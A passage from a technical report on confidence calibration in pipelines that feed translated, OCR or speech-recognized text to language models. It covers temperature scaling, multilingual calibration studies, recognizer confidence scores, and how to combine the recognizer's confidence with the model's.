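Instead of moving the threshold, an application can adjust the confidence. The usual method is temperature scaling. Before a model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option, and temperature scaling divides these scores by a constant $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three options have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 0.71 at $T = 1.5$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The order of the options stays the same, so the answers and the accuracy don't change. Developers choose $T$ by finding the value that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

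Du and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled items. This cut the average ECE for languages other than English from 4.1% to 2.9%, but fitting on 50 items did not help.

Reusing the temperature fitted in English overcorrected on average, turning 2.7 points of overconfidence into 2.1 points of underconfidence. Much of the harm came from the two Qwen3.5 models, whose ECE rose from 4.8% to 13.6%. For the 21 models built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, the English temperature gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement from fitting a separate temperature for each language. It may therefore be a reasonable stopgap for a language without labelled data, but only after checking that it doesn't worsen the model's calibration.

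These ECE values pool all the items in a language, so overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another. English had a pooled ECE of 5.2%, which was worse than the average of the other languages. When the researchers computed ECE for each type of task and averaged the results, English was better calibrated, at 7.2% compared with 9.5% for Tamil and 9.8% for Thai.

### Human and machine translations of the same items

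Of the translated items, people had translated or written 64%, the benchmarks' creators had machine-translated 15%, and Du and colleagues used a large language model to translate the remaining 21% because no version existed in the target language.

| Source of the item | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −4.1 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| Machine translation by benchmark creators | −5.3 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
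| LLM translation by Du and colleagues | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The three groups contain different tasks and languages, so the results don't show that LLM translations solve the problem. For example, all the non-English versions of When2Call, a test of when a model should use a tool, are LLM translations. The models lost only 0.5 points on it, perhaps because the translations were good or the task is just as easy in any language. The benchmark creators' machine translations include a hard knowledge test and a test about harmful requests. Human translators translated most of the Swahili toxicity items, while the Tamil ones are LLM translations, so comparing the two languages also compares the two kinds of translation.

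To remove this overlap, the researchers ran a paired test on XNLI and on Belebele, a reading comprehension benchmark. All 25 models answered the same items in English, in the existing human translation and in a new LLM translation.

The models scored higher on LLM translations than on human translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% with LLM translation and 94.1% with human translation. On XNLI, the figures were 91.2%, 87.1% and 81.2%. Overconfidence was usually lower with LLM translation. Averaged over the ten XNLI languages, it was 3.6 points for human translations and 1.4 for LLM translations. In Vietnamese, it was 8.2 and 2.4.

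The paired test shows that the translation itself affects both accuracy and confidence, at least for these two benchmarks and one translating model. It also suggests that test sets translated by LLMs understate how much worse models perform outside English. But it doesn't show why the LLM translations are easier. They may contain fewer mistakes. They may also follow the English wording more closely, as Du and colleagues suggest, which would help models trained mostly on English even if the text reads less naturally to a native speaker.

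### Weak skill or a faulty translation

None of these comparisons isolates translation error, because nobody checked item by item whether the translation preserved the correct answer. A human translation can contain errors, and an accurate LLM translation can still be hard for a model with weak Tamil. Translation error also distorts the scoring. If a translator reverses a question, a model that confidently and correctly answers the reversed question is marked wrong and appears overconfident.

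*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) reports how GPT-4o and o1 answered a multiple-choice physics test in English and in translation. In English, they answered the questions that don't need an image correctly in all 190 attempts. After translation into other languages, 17 of 1,007 responses were wrong. Some translations had changed the question so that a different option, or none, was correct, and others had changed the options. The study lists chance and weak skill in the new language as other possible causes of the wrong answers. It measured only the models' accuracy, not their confidence.

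The models in the decision study all read the same Tamil items, so comparing them gives another estimate of how much translation errors lowered scores. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points in Tamil, while the 13 built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Bad translations can't easily explain that difference. Translation errors that no model could overcome probably account for at most about 4 points, and most of the rest of the Qwen models' loss must come from weak Tamil. The estimate is rough, since a model with better Tamil may also be better at working out what a clumsy translation means.

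Overconfidence followed the same pattern, growing in Tamil by 5.3 points for the Qwen3.8 models and 1.5 points for the Gemma models. So a model's confidence can fall less than its accuracy even when the evidence is still in the prompt and most of the difficulty is in reading the language.

### Calibration in stronger and weaker languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and confidence of eight families of open-weight models on human-translated multiple-choice tests in more than 100 languages. Most of the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for two of them on MMMLU, a translated knowledge test in 15 languages. The published averages combine English with the other languages that have plenty of training text, but the table lists English separately.

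| Languages | LLaMA3: accuracy | LLaMA3: ECE | LLaMA3: AUROC | Aya: accuracy | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 4.6% | 0.80 | 57% | 20.7% | 0.75 |
| Eight other high-resource languages | 45% | 23.8% | 0.66 | 51% | 24.7% | 0.70 |
| Six low-resource languages | 36% | 23.0% | 0.61 | 38% | 29.6% | 0.65 |

LLaMA3's ECE differs much more between English and the other two language groups than between those two groups. AUROC falls more steadily across the three groups, as it did on Belebele's larger set of languages, where it was higher for languages with more text on the web.

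On a separate set of MMMLU questions, LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, with average confidence of 36% and accuracy of 43%. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident, with 77% confidence and 49% accuracy. Although their ECEs are similar, a high confidence threshold would reject many of LLaMA3's right answers and accept many of Aya's wrong ones. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model is accurate. LLaMA3's ECE was only 8.2% in Yoruba, but its accuracy was 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

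LLaMA3 needed different corrections for different languages, so using one temperature for all of them slightly raised its ECE, from 22.4% to 23.4%. For Aya, which was overconfident almost everywhere, the same method cut ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%.

Zhou and colleagues had more success by examining the models' earlier layers. Normally only the last layer produces probabilities, but they applied the output step to every layer and recorded how much probability each gave to the final answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. They suspect that training focused on English makes the last layers less suited to other languages.

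Their method selects, for each language, the layers that are better calibrated than the last one and averages their probabilities. It cut LLaMA3's ECE from 22.4% to 6.0% and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Adding a temperature for each language lowered ECE to 4.3%. For Aya, the two steps together cut ECE from 24.4% to 4.9% but left AUROC at 0.68, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average but was no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. The method needs open weights and some labelled examples in each language.

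Fine-tuning models to follow instructions is one likely source of the problem. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that this fine-tuning in high-resource languages raised models' confidence in low-resource languages but hardly improved their accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty, reduced this mismatch. Du and colleagues also tried label smoothing, but it made no clear difference to their gap.

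The strongest models may have less of a problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) translated test questions into Marathi and found only small changes in ECE for frontier models, including GPT-5.4. Chance could explain most of these changes. The result covers only one language, and questions translated directly from English may be easier than ones a Marathi speaker would write. Still, the large gaps in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters probably shouldn't be taken as typical of the best current systems.

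### Translating the input into English

In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested how much of a prompt should be in English. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both. On Belebele, they also tested prompts with only some parts, such as the question or the passage, in English.

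The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, after temperature scaling. The high tier includes English, French, Spanish and Hindi; the middle tier includes Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili; and the low tier includes only Urdu and Yoruba. MMLU-ProX-Lite tests specialist knowledge, with ten options per question and no reading passage.

| Benchmark and tier | LLaMA: original | LLaMA: English | LLaMA: both | Qwen: original | Qwen: English | Qwen: both |
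|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, high | 81 / 9 | 82 / 10 | 82 / 9 | 80 / 9 | 88 / 7 | 89 / 8 |
| Belebele, middle | 69 / 14 | 65 / 12 | 62 / 10 | 66 / 11 | 87 / 9 | 80 / 11 |
| Belebele, low | 45 / 12 | 44 / 13 | 44 / 14 | 46 / 9 | 85 / 6 | 82 / 9 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, high | 35 / 11 | 31 / 13 | 39 / 12 | 38 / 14 | 36 / 13 | 45 / 15 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, middle | 26 / 13 | 35 / 10 | 32 / 12 | 33 / 14 | 35 / 17 | 46 / 22 |
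| MMLU-ProX-Lite, low | 23 / 10 | 29 / 13 | 34 / 13 | 29 / 13 | 36 / 18 | 45 / 18 |

Qwen's result in the low tier of Belebele is the clearest case for translation. Translating the text into English raised its accuracy from 46% to 85% and slightly lowered its ECE. In the original languages, its average confidence matched its 46% accuracy, which shows that a model's confidence can be suitably low on text it handles poorly.

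Giving Qwen both languages on MMLU-ProX-Lite raised its accuracy but also its ECE. In the middle tier, its confidence was 56% and its accuracy was 46%. Mitra and Agrawal see a trade-off between accuracy and reliability, but the ECE differences may be partly noise because each tier has only 92 to 189 questions from this benchmark. Even when everything is in English and the prompts are nearly the same in each tier, Qwen's ECE ranges from 13% to 18%.

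LLaMA's results are harder to interpret. With English input on Belebele, LLaMA's accuracy should be similar in every tier, as Qwen's is, but it drops from 82% to 44% across the tiers. The instructions still asked for an answer in the original language, which may have confused the model more when that language was a smaller one.

Translating only the question helped less than translating the passage too. Mitra and Agrawal think this is because the model then has to match an English question to evidence in another language. But mixing languages doesn't always lower accuracy. *Science Across Languages* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate scientific papers out of English, and quiz accuracy was 95.6% with translated questions and 97.2% with the questions left in English.

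Mitra and Agrawal also tested a system that adds English only when the model's confidence is low or its layers disagree. With this system, Qwen reached 71% accuracy and an ECE of 13% in the low tier of Belebele, both worse than when it used English throughout. The English text came from the benchmark itself and has none of the errors that a translation program would add, so these results are close to a best case for translating the input.

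Real machine translation gave a less favourable result for some questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models 2,147 factual questions in nine languages, including Thai, Arabic and Hungarian. The models answered each question in its original language and again after GPT-4o translated it into English, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some questions were about widely known facts, such as the capital of Lombardy, and others were about local subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one language.

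| Questions | Average ECE, original language | Average ECE, translated into English | Effect of translation on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known facts | 0.13 | 0.06 | Usually better |
| Local facts | 0.50 | 0.48 | Usually worse |

For widely known facts, translation improved both accuracy and calibration, so the benefit of reading English outweighed the harm from GPT-4o's translation errors. For local facts, accuracy usually fell and calibration barely changed. The ECE of about 0.5 on local questions means severe overconfidence, because no model got more than about 38% of them right and underconfidence can't account for most of a gap that large.

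Translation may have hurt partly because it can make names less specific. One question was which Cantonese opera singer Wu Qianfeng trained under. Chinese names written with different characters can share one English spelling, so a translation that is correct by ordinary standards can still lose detail that would have helped the model recall the answer. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the models may simply have learned local facts from text in the local language.

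The five models that reason in writing before they answer were among the six best calibrated overall. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The difference between well-known and local facts seems more likely to last, because it depends on how much has been written about a subject.

### When the translation changes the meaning

The worst case for a cascade is a fluent translation that changes the meaning, such as the reversed question about the Grainger Market in the NoiseQA study. No published study seems to have compared a model's confidence on accurate translations with its confidence on translations like these. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but their averages don't separate the translator's errors from the other effects of translating a question into English.

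*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) tested the accuracy and confidence of language models that translate with the help of retrieved notes, such as the meaning of an idiom. When the researchers supplied misleading notes, the translations of the idioms became much less accurate, but the model's token probabilities for those words became more concentrated, meaning that it was more confident. The notes were deliberately wrong, so this doesn't show how often translation models are confidently wrong in normal use. Quality estimation can flag some doubtful passages. For users who can't read the translation, *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (Sible and Chiang, 2025) describes a system that marks the words in the original that it has probably mistranslated.

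An application can also keep the original text beside the translation, as in Mitra and Agrawal's prompts with both languages. A model that can process some German could detect that *halb drei* and "half past three" don't match. Whether it would do so and lower its confidence, instead of relying on the English, is still untested, because the two versions in their prompts always had the same meaning.

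## What the upstream system's own confidence measures

When a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, an OCR system computes a probability for each reading but outputs only one reading. An application could keep that reading's probability and use it to judge the language model's answer. Whether this helps depends on how well the scores distinguish right words from wrong ones. The studies of recognizers below tested this by checking the scores against correct transcripts, but none had a language model answer questions from the text.

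### How a recognizer scores a word

Recognizers that write a transcript token by token convert raw scores into token probabilities as a language model does, using the temperature scaling formula with $T = 1$. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, call the probability of the chosen token its softmax confidence. This measure doesn't capture how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, so researchers also use the margin over the second most likely token, or the entropy of all the probabilities. These measures can disagree, as in this invented example of two damaged digits.

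| Digit | Probabilities | Top reading | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged | 0.60 for 1, 0.38 for 7, 0.02 for 4 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Faded | 0.60 for 1, 0.05 for each of eight others | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.50 |

The smudged digit is more doubtful than the faded one by margin, but less doubtful by entropy. Margin is probably better for detecting a close choice between two plausible readings.

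A word often consists of several tokens or characters, so the recognizer also has to combine their scores. If the four digits of "1250" have confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99, the mean is 0.89, the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.58. The mean partly hides the doubtful digit, although one wrong digit makes the amount wrong. Jia and Van hamme used the mean for softmax confidence. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that the minimum worked best for Whisper's token probabilities.

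Beam search also complicates softmax confidence. The recognizer keeps several partial transcripts and outputs the one with the highest total score. That transcript can contain a token that was the second choice at its step, because the words around it fit well. The token's softmax confidence can't exceed 0.5, since another token was at least as probable, and a token ranked $r$-th can't exceed $1/r$. Softmax confidence is therefore systematically too low for correct tokens that weren't the first choice, even though it tends to be too high overall.

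Older speech recognizers had a richer source of confidence, a network of many competing transcripts called a lattice. They could score a word by the share of the total probability given to transcripts containing it. Systems like Whisper don't produce a lattice.

Developers can instead train a separate confidence estimator. They run the recognizer on recordings with known transcripts, label each output token as right or wrong, and train a small network to predict the label. Its inputs may include the token's probability, the probabilities of alternative tokens and the recognizer's internal values.

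### Errors that the scores can miss

A recognizer gives a score to each word it outputs, so a word that it drops has no score. If it drops the "not" from "may not sublet" in a lease, every remaining word can be correct and have a high score. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, aligned 810 speech transcripts with the correct text and had to leave 7,489 missing words out of their analysis of confidence. Jia and Van hamme also excluded missing words. Aggarwal and colleagues mention an earlier estimator that also predicts the number of missing words, but a count doesn't identify which words are missing.

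A recognizer can also give a wrong word a high score because it favours likely text. Suppose a blurred surname fits "Tayler" twice as well as "Taylor", but "Taylor" was 50 times as common in the recognizer's training text. If the recognizer combines the two by Bayes' rule, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of "Taylor", so its confidence in "Taylor" is 96%.

This confidence may be well calibrated across ordinary documents, but not in an archive where both spellings are equally common. There, the chance that the name is "Taylor" is only one in three. The score doesn't show how much of the 96% came from the image and how much from the frequency of the name.

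There seems to be no published study of how much confidence recognizers assign specifically to fluent misreadings. Such misreadings are probably common, though. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 59% of OCR errors produce another real word, such as "post" for "cost".

### Whisper's confidence in noise

*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* measured how often Whisper is confidently wrong. The researchers tested the medium-sized English version on 400 sentences, each mixed at 29 levels with artificial noise that had the pitch range and rhythm of speech but no words. They removed transcripts that looked obviously invented, so the results mainly concern ordinary recognition errors.

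The researchers called a token overconfident if it was wrong but had a softmax confidence of at least 0.7. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the share of all tokens that were overconfident, before and after they adjusted the scores.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Overconfident tokens, before | After | ECE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
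| 0 to +5 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 10.2% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

In heavy noise, roughly 10–20% of tokens were wrong but had high confidence. Whisper's confidence was more informative in moderate noise, where it fell roughly in line with accuracy. Its word error rate began to rise quickly below 0 dB, but its calibration stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB.

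The adjustment is a selective form of temperature scaling. A small classifier first predicts whether a token is overconfident. Its inputs include the token's probability, margin and entropy, the five highest raw scores, and a summary of the first three seconds of sound. If it flags the token, another small network chooses a temperature for it:

$$T_i = 1 + \ln(1 + e^{g_i}),$$

where $g_i$ is that network's output for token $i$. This temperature is always above 1, so it lowers the confidence of a token that was the recognizer's top choice. Tokens that the classifier doesn't flag keep their original scores.

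Between −18 and −5 dB, the adjustment cut ECE from 8.6% to 3.6%. The share of overconfident tokens fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. The classifier identified about 70% of the overconfident tokens, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident.

The adjustment did little to separate right tokens from wrong ones. It lowered the equal error rate only from 28.8% to 27.8%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected. The adjustment also made calibration worse between −5 and +5 dB, probably because the researchers had trained it only on heavier noise. Anyone using it would therefore need to test it on recordings from their own application, especially since the study covers one version of Whisper and one kind of artificial noise.

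### Finding the wrong words in a speech transcript

Kuhn and colleagues tested confidence on more ordinary recordings, running 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech recognizers, including Whisper and services from Amazon, Google and IBM. They compared each transcript's average confidence with its WER, and each word's confidence with whether the word was right. The table shows six of the nine recognizers.

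| Recognizer | WER | Average confidence | Correlation with WER, transcripts | Correlation with correctness, words | AUROC, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | −0.88 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | −0.64 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | −0.61 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | −0.57 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | −0.42 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

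Confidence was better at identifying bad transcripts than wrong words. Part of the difference is statistical, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome tends to be low when one outcome is rare. But the error-detection results were also poor. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong, and they included only 36–64% of the errors.

For Whisper, 48% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 54% of the errors. At those rates, in a 1,000-word transcript with 80 wrong words, the flags would cover about 90 words, including 43 of the errors, and miss the other 37. An AUROC of 0.83 can sound much better than this because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are. When most words are right, flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces many false alarms.

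These results are also close to a best case, because the researchers used the correct transcripts to choose the thresholds. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so an application that switched recognizers would need a new threshold.

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the audio, with or without doubtful words underlined. The corrections reduced WER by 47% without underlining, 48% with a moderate amount and 45% with a lot, but these differences were not statistically significant. The participants could hear the original speech, though they could not replay it, so the result may not apply to a language model that has only the text.

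### Training a better estimator

Aggarwal and colleagues got much better scores by turning a copy of Whisper into a confidence estimator. They replaced its final layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that produces a number between 0 and 1. The copy receives the recording and the finished transcript and estimates whether each word is right. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of English speech from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and used the score of a word's last token for the whole word.

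The AUROC of Whisper's own token probabilities averaged 0.76 across nine test sets, compared with 0.88 for the large version of the estimator. The improvement was greatest on recordings of dinner-party conversations, from 0.69 to 0.90. The estimator also outperformed the token probabilities in French, Italian and Portuguese, although the researchers had trained it only on English.

The estimator can also score transcripts from other recognizers. On one set of audiobook recordings, its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for a commercial service's own scores. An application could therefore use the estimator with a service that provides poor scores or none. But the estimator needs the original audio, and its large version takes a lot of computation. The study is also better evidence about ranking than about calibration, because the researchers recalibrated all the scores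 before computing the one measure that depends on the scores' values rather than only their order.

Jia and Van hamme built a far smaller estimator, with about 600 parameters for scoring tokens. It uses a token's score and rank, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. A similar version scores whole words. Both work with several kinds of recognizer because they use only numbers that beam search already produces.

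The researchers tested it mainly with a recognizer that they had trained on audiobooks. The table gives results for words.

| Recordings and confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, softmax | 1.7% | 0.93 |
| Audiobooks, estimator | 0.4% | 0.90 |
| Common Voice, softmax | 23.8% | 0.79 |
| Common Voice, estimator trained on audiobooks | 18.6% | 0.78 |
| Common Voice, estimator trained on Common Voice | 2.3% | 0.89 |

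On audiobooks, the estimator improved calibration but made the scores slightly worse at separating right words from wrong ones, so the original softmax scores would be better for an application that only ranks words by doubt. On Common Voice, where the recognizer's word error rate was 45.8%, the estimator helped much more after training on 20,000 utterances from the same collection. A good result on clean speech is therefore weak evidence of how well the estimator will work on an organization's own recordings.

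Jia and Van hamme also point out that their estimator uses only the highest-scoring transcript. If several transcripts have almost the same total score, it can't detect that uncertainty. An N-best list would show the competing transcripts.

### Confidence in scanned text

Two studies suggest that OCR confidence is better for judging whole texts than for finding individual errors. *Bounding the Probability of Error for High Precision Recognition* (2009) found no threshold on the confidence of Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, that gave more than about 95% word accuracy across all the test documents. Some documents had a threshold that removed every error, but the same threshold failed on others. Springmann, Fink and Schulz (2016) found that the mean character confidence of another program, OCRopus, correlated with accuracy well enough to help choose among recognition models without a correct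 transcript.

Calibration varies widely between products. Hemmer and colleagues tested six OCR systems on receipts, forms and other administrative documents. Each confidence score applied to a box of text, which could hold a word or a whole line.

| System | Share of boxes with an error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2–6% | 1.1–3.0% |
| Microsoft | 2–6% | 1.4–3.0% |
| Google | 1–10% | 2.3–3.6% |
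| DocTR | 9–20% | 2.5–5.4% |
| EasyOCR | 44–76% | 10.3–17.4% |
| PaddleOCR | 20–37% | 11.5–22.6% |

The ranges cover four sets of documents. EasyOCR and PaddleOCR have high error rates partly because their boxes are larger, and a long line is more likely than a single word to contain an error.

The commercial systems' low ECEs don't show whether their scores can be used to find errors, or whether the scores are too high or too low. On one set of documents, Google's ECE was 3.6% although only 1.2% of its boxes were wrong. Overconfidence can account for at most 1.2 points of that ECE, so most of it must come from underconfidence.

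Libraries have tested whether average confidence can replace manual checking in deciding which pages need another OCR run. Cuper, van Dongen and Koster (2023), in *Unraveling Confidence*, used average confidence to sort digitized texts by quality with 83% accuracy. But they found that an organization has to recalculate how confidence converts to quality for each OCR setup and each company that produces the scans. In one company's files, pages with higher confidence tended to have more errors.

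The Berlin State Library ran a similar test on historical documents, reported in *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?* (Bubula, Baierer and colleagues, 2025). The test compared average word confidence with WER for four OCR programs on small collections with correct transcripts. For Tesseract, the correlation ranged from −0.84 to −0.95, so higher confidence was a good sign of fewer errors. The correlations were mostly weaker for the other programs, at −0.72 and −0.92 for Calamari, −0.50 and −0.81 for Eynollah, and −0.75 and −0.39 for Kraken.

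A strong correlation still doesn't give the same score the same meaning everywhere. Bubula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each collection to predict WER from confidence $c$. For Tesseract, two of the lines are

$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{Belgian newspapers}} = 1.045 - 1.234\,c, \qquad \mathrm{WER}_{\text{Berlin books}} = 1.565 - 1.652\,c.$$

At an average confidence of 0.80, these predict a word error rate of about 6% for the newspapers and 24% for the books. Tesseract processed the two collections with different recognition models, and the researchers say the models' scores are not directly comparable.

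They then examined Tesseract's confidence on almost 5 million pages. The average was 0.785, which would correspond to a WER of about 27% if the line for the Berlin books holds for the whole collection. Average confidence rose from 0.67 for 15th-century documents to 0.88 for 20th-century ones. The researchers interpret this as a rise in accuracy, which is plausible because the main recognition model was trained on typefaces from the 19th and 20th centuries. However, most of these pages have no correct transcript to confirm it.

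### Why translation needs a different score

A translation model also computes token probabilities, but they are harder to interpret because a sentence can have many correct translations. A model might divide its probability between "The appointment is at half past two" and "The appointment is at 2:30 pm", so each wording has a fairly low probability even though both give the right time. This is less of a problem for a recognizer because there is usually only one correct transcript, apart from small differences in spelling and punctuation.

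Quality estimation avoids some of this difficulty by examining the source and the translation together. A typical system learns from human ratings to predict a score for each sentence. Those ratings reflect many things, including grammar, style and the seriousness of any mistakes, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean there is an 85% chance that the time of the appointment was translated correctly.

In the *halb drei* example, the wrong translation, "half past three", reads better than the correct but awkward "14:30 o'clock". A good quality estimation system might catch the mistake, since it has the German text. But even a correct overall ranking of the two translations wouldn't show how likely a particular fact is to be right.

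In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2023), Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues tested whether widely used translation metrics, such as chrF and COMET, predict success on later tasks. They translated inputs for systems that answered questions, tracked the state of a conversation or turned sentences into formal commands. For individual sentences, the correlation between metric scores and task success was negligible. They recommended that future metrics label errors instead of only giving a score.

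That study measured task success, not the confidence of the system that used the translation. It also predates the newest translation and quality estimation models, which may do better. With labels, one could at least check whether an error affects the words the answer depends on.

### The whole text and the words that decide the answer

An application can average confidence over the whole transcript or look only at the words that decide the answer. For a transcript of $n$ words with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the average is

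$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

If $D$ is the set of words the answer depends on, a simple score for those words is the lowest one:

$$c_D = \min_{i \in D} c_i.$$

Suppose a user asks for the totals on two invoices of 300 words each. One is a crisp scan with a stain on the total, so the recognizer gives the total a confidence of 0.60 and every other word 0.98. The other is a faint copy with the total in bold type, so the recognizer gives the total 0.99 and every other word 0.90. The stained invoice has the higher average confidence, 0.98 compared with 0.90, but its total is much more likely to be wrong.

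The average is still useful for choosing pages to scan again, and perhaps for questions about the general subject of a document. It is also easier to estimate, because averaging over hundreds of words cancels much of the random error in their scores. This helps explain why Kuhn and colleagues found confidence more informative about transcripts than about words. Averaging doesn't help with a question about one name or amount.

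An application also has to identify the words that decide the answer. If the model answers with an amount, the application may be able to find that amount in the transcript and look up its score. If the question is whether a lease allows subletting, the answer may depend on several words, including a "not" that the recognizer dropped. If three decisive words each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 86%, and a missing word could lower it further.

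An application that uses the scores of the decisive words therefore has to save each word's score and position in the transcript, because it can't recover the score of a single amount from the page average. It can still compute the average later from the saved scores.

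## Combining the two confidences after the model has answered

An application that saves the recognizer's scores can combine them with the language model's confidence once the model has answered. Probability theory gives a rule for this, but the rule requires information that most cascades discard. An application can also learn how to combine the scores from answers that people have checked. Researchers have tested this on invoices, receipts and similar forms and measured confidence as well as accuracy, but their results leave it unclear how much the recognizer's scores contribute.

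### Adding up the possible readings

Let $X$ be the scan or recording, $t$ a possible reading of it, and $A$ the event that a particular answer is right. Only one reading can be correct, so the law of total probability gives

$$P(A \mid X) = \sum_t P(t \mid X)\,P(A \mid t, X).$$

A text model can't supply the last factor, because it doesn't have $X$. But if the text contains everything in the source that bears on the answer, $X$ adds nothing once the correct reading is known, and

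$$P(A \mid X) = \sum_t P(t \mid X)\,P(A \mid t).$$

The recognizer assigns a probability to each possible reading, and the language model assigns a probability to the answer given that reading. Multiplying the two for each reading and summing the products gives the overall probability of the answer. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, derive the same formula for speech translation, with a translation in place of the answer. An ordinary cascade keeps only the term for the recognizer's best transcript.

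Suppose a smudged ledger entry gives the date a ship left port, and the recognizer produces three possible readings. One user asks what month the ship left, and another asks for the exact date. The model uses the best reading to answer "June" to the first user and "17 June" to the second. The table shows the probability the model assigns to each answer under each reading.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Support for "June" | Support for "17 June" |
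|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 11 June | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 17 July | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The low values aren't zero because an earlier entry mentions that the ship was due to leave on 17 June. The totals are

$$\text{June: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83,$$

$$\text{17 June: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.59.$$

Given only the best reading, the model's confidence is 0.90 for both the month and the exact date. Multiplying that by the recognizer's confidence in the reading gives 0.54 for both. An application with a threshold of 0.80 would accept both answers if it used the model's confidence and reject both if it used the product. If it used the sum, it would accept the month and send the exact date to a person, because the main doubt is about the day.

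The product is too low for "June" because it treats the answer as wrong whenever the best reading is wrong. If $p$ is the probability of the best reading and $s$ is the answer's support under it, the true total lies between $ps$ and $ps + (1 - p)$. In the ledger example, that range is 0.54 to 0.94. If the best reading had a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.6, the range would be 0.88 to 0.90, and the alternatives would hardly matter. An application can therefore limit the extra work to answers that depend on doubtful words.

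In the earlier invoice example, the product of the two confidences is exact because a misread amount never led to a right answer. The model reported 97% confidence on both crisp scans and faded faxes. If the recognizer reported its true accuracy of 99% on the scans and 81% on the faxes, the products would be 96.0% and 78.6%, the actual accuracy on each kind of page. A 95% threshold would then accept the answers from the scans and reject those from the faxes.

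### Computing the sum in practice

To compute the sum, the application has the model answer from the best reading. It then substitutes each alternative reading in turn and finds the probability the model assigns to the same answer. With an open-weight model, it can calculate this directly from the answer's token probabilities. Otherwise, it can sample answers from each reading and count those that mean the same as the original answer, so that "17 June" matches "June 17th".

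This can also change which answer the application gives. Suppose the best reading has a probability of 0.4 and supports one answer at 0.9, while two other readings, at 0.3 each, both support a different answer at 0.9. If neither answer has any other support, the first totals 0.36 and the second 0.54, so the best reading leads to the less probable answer.

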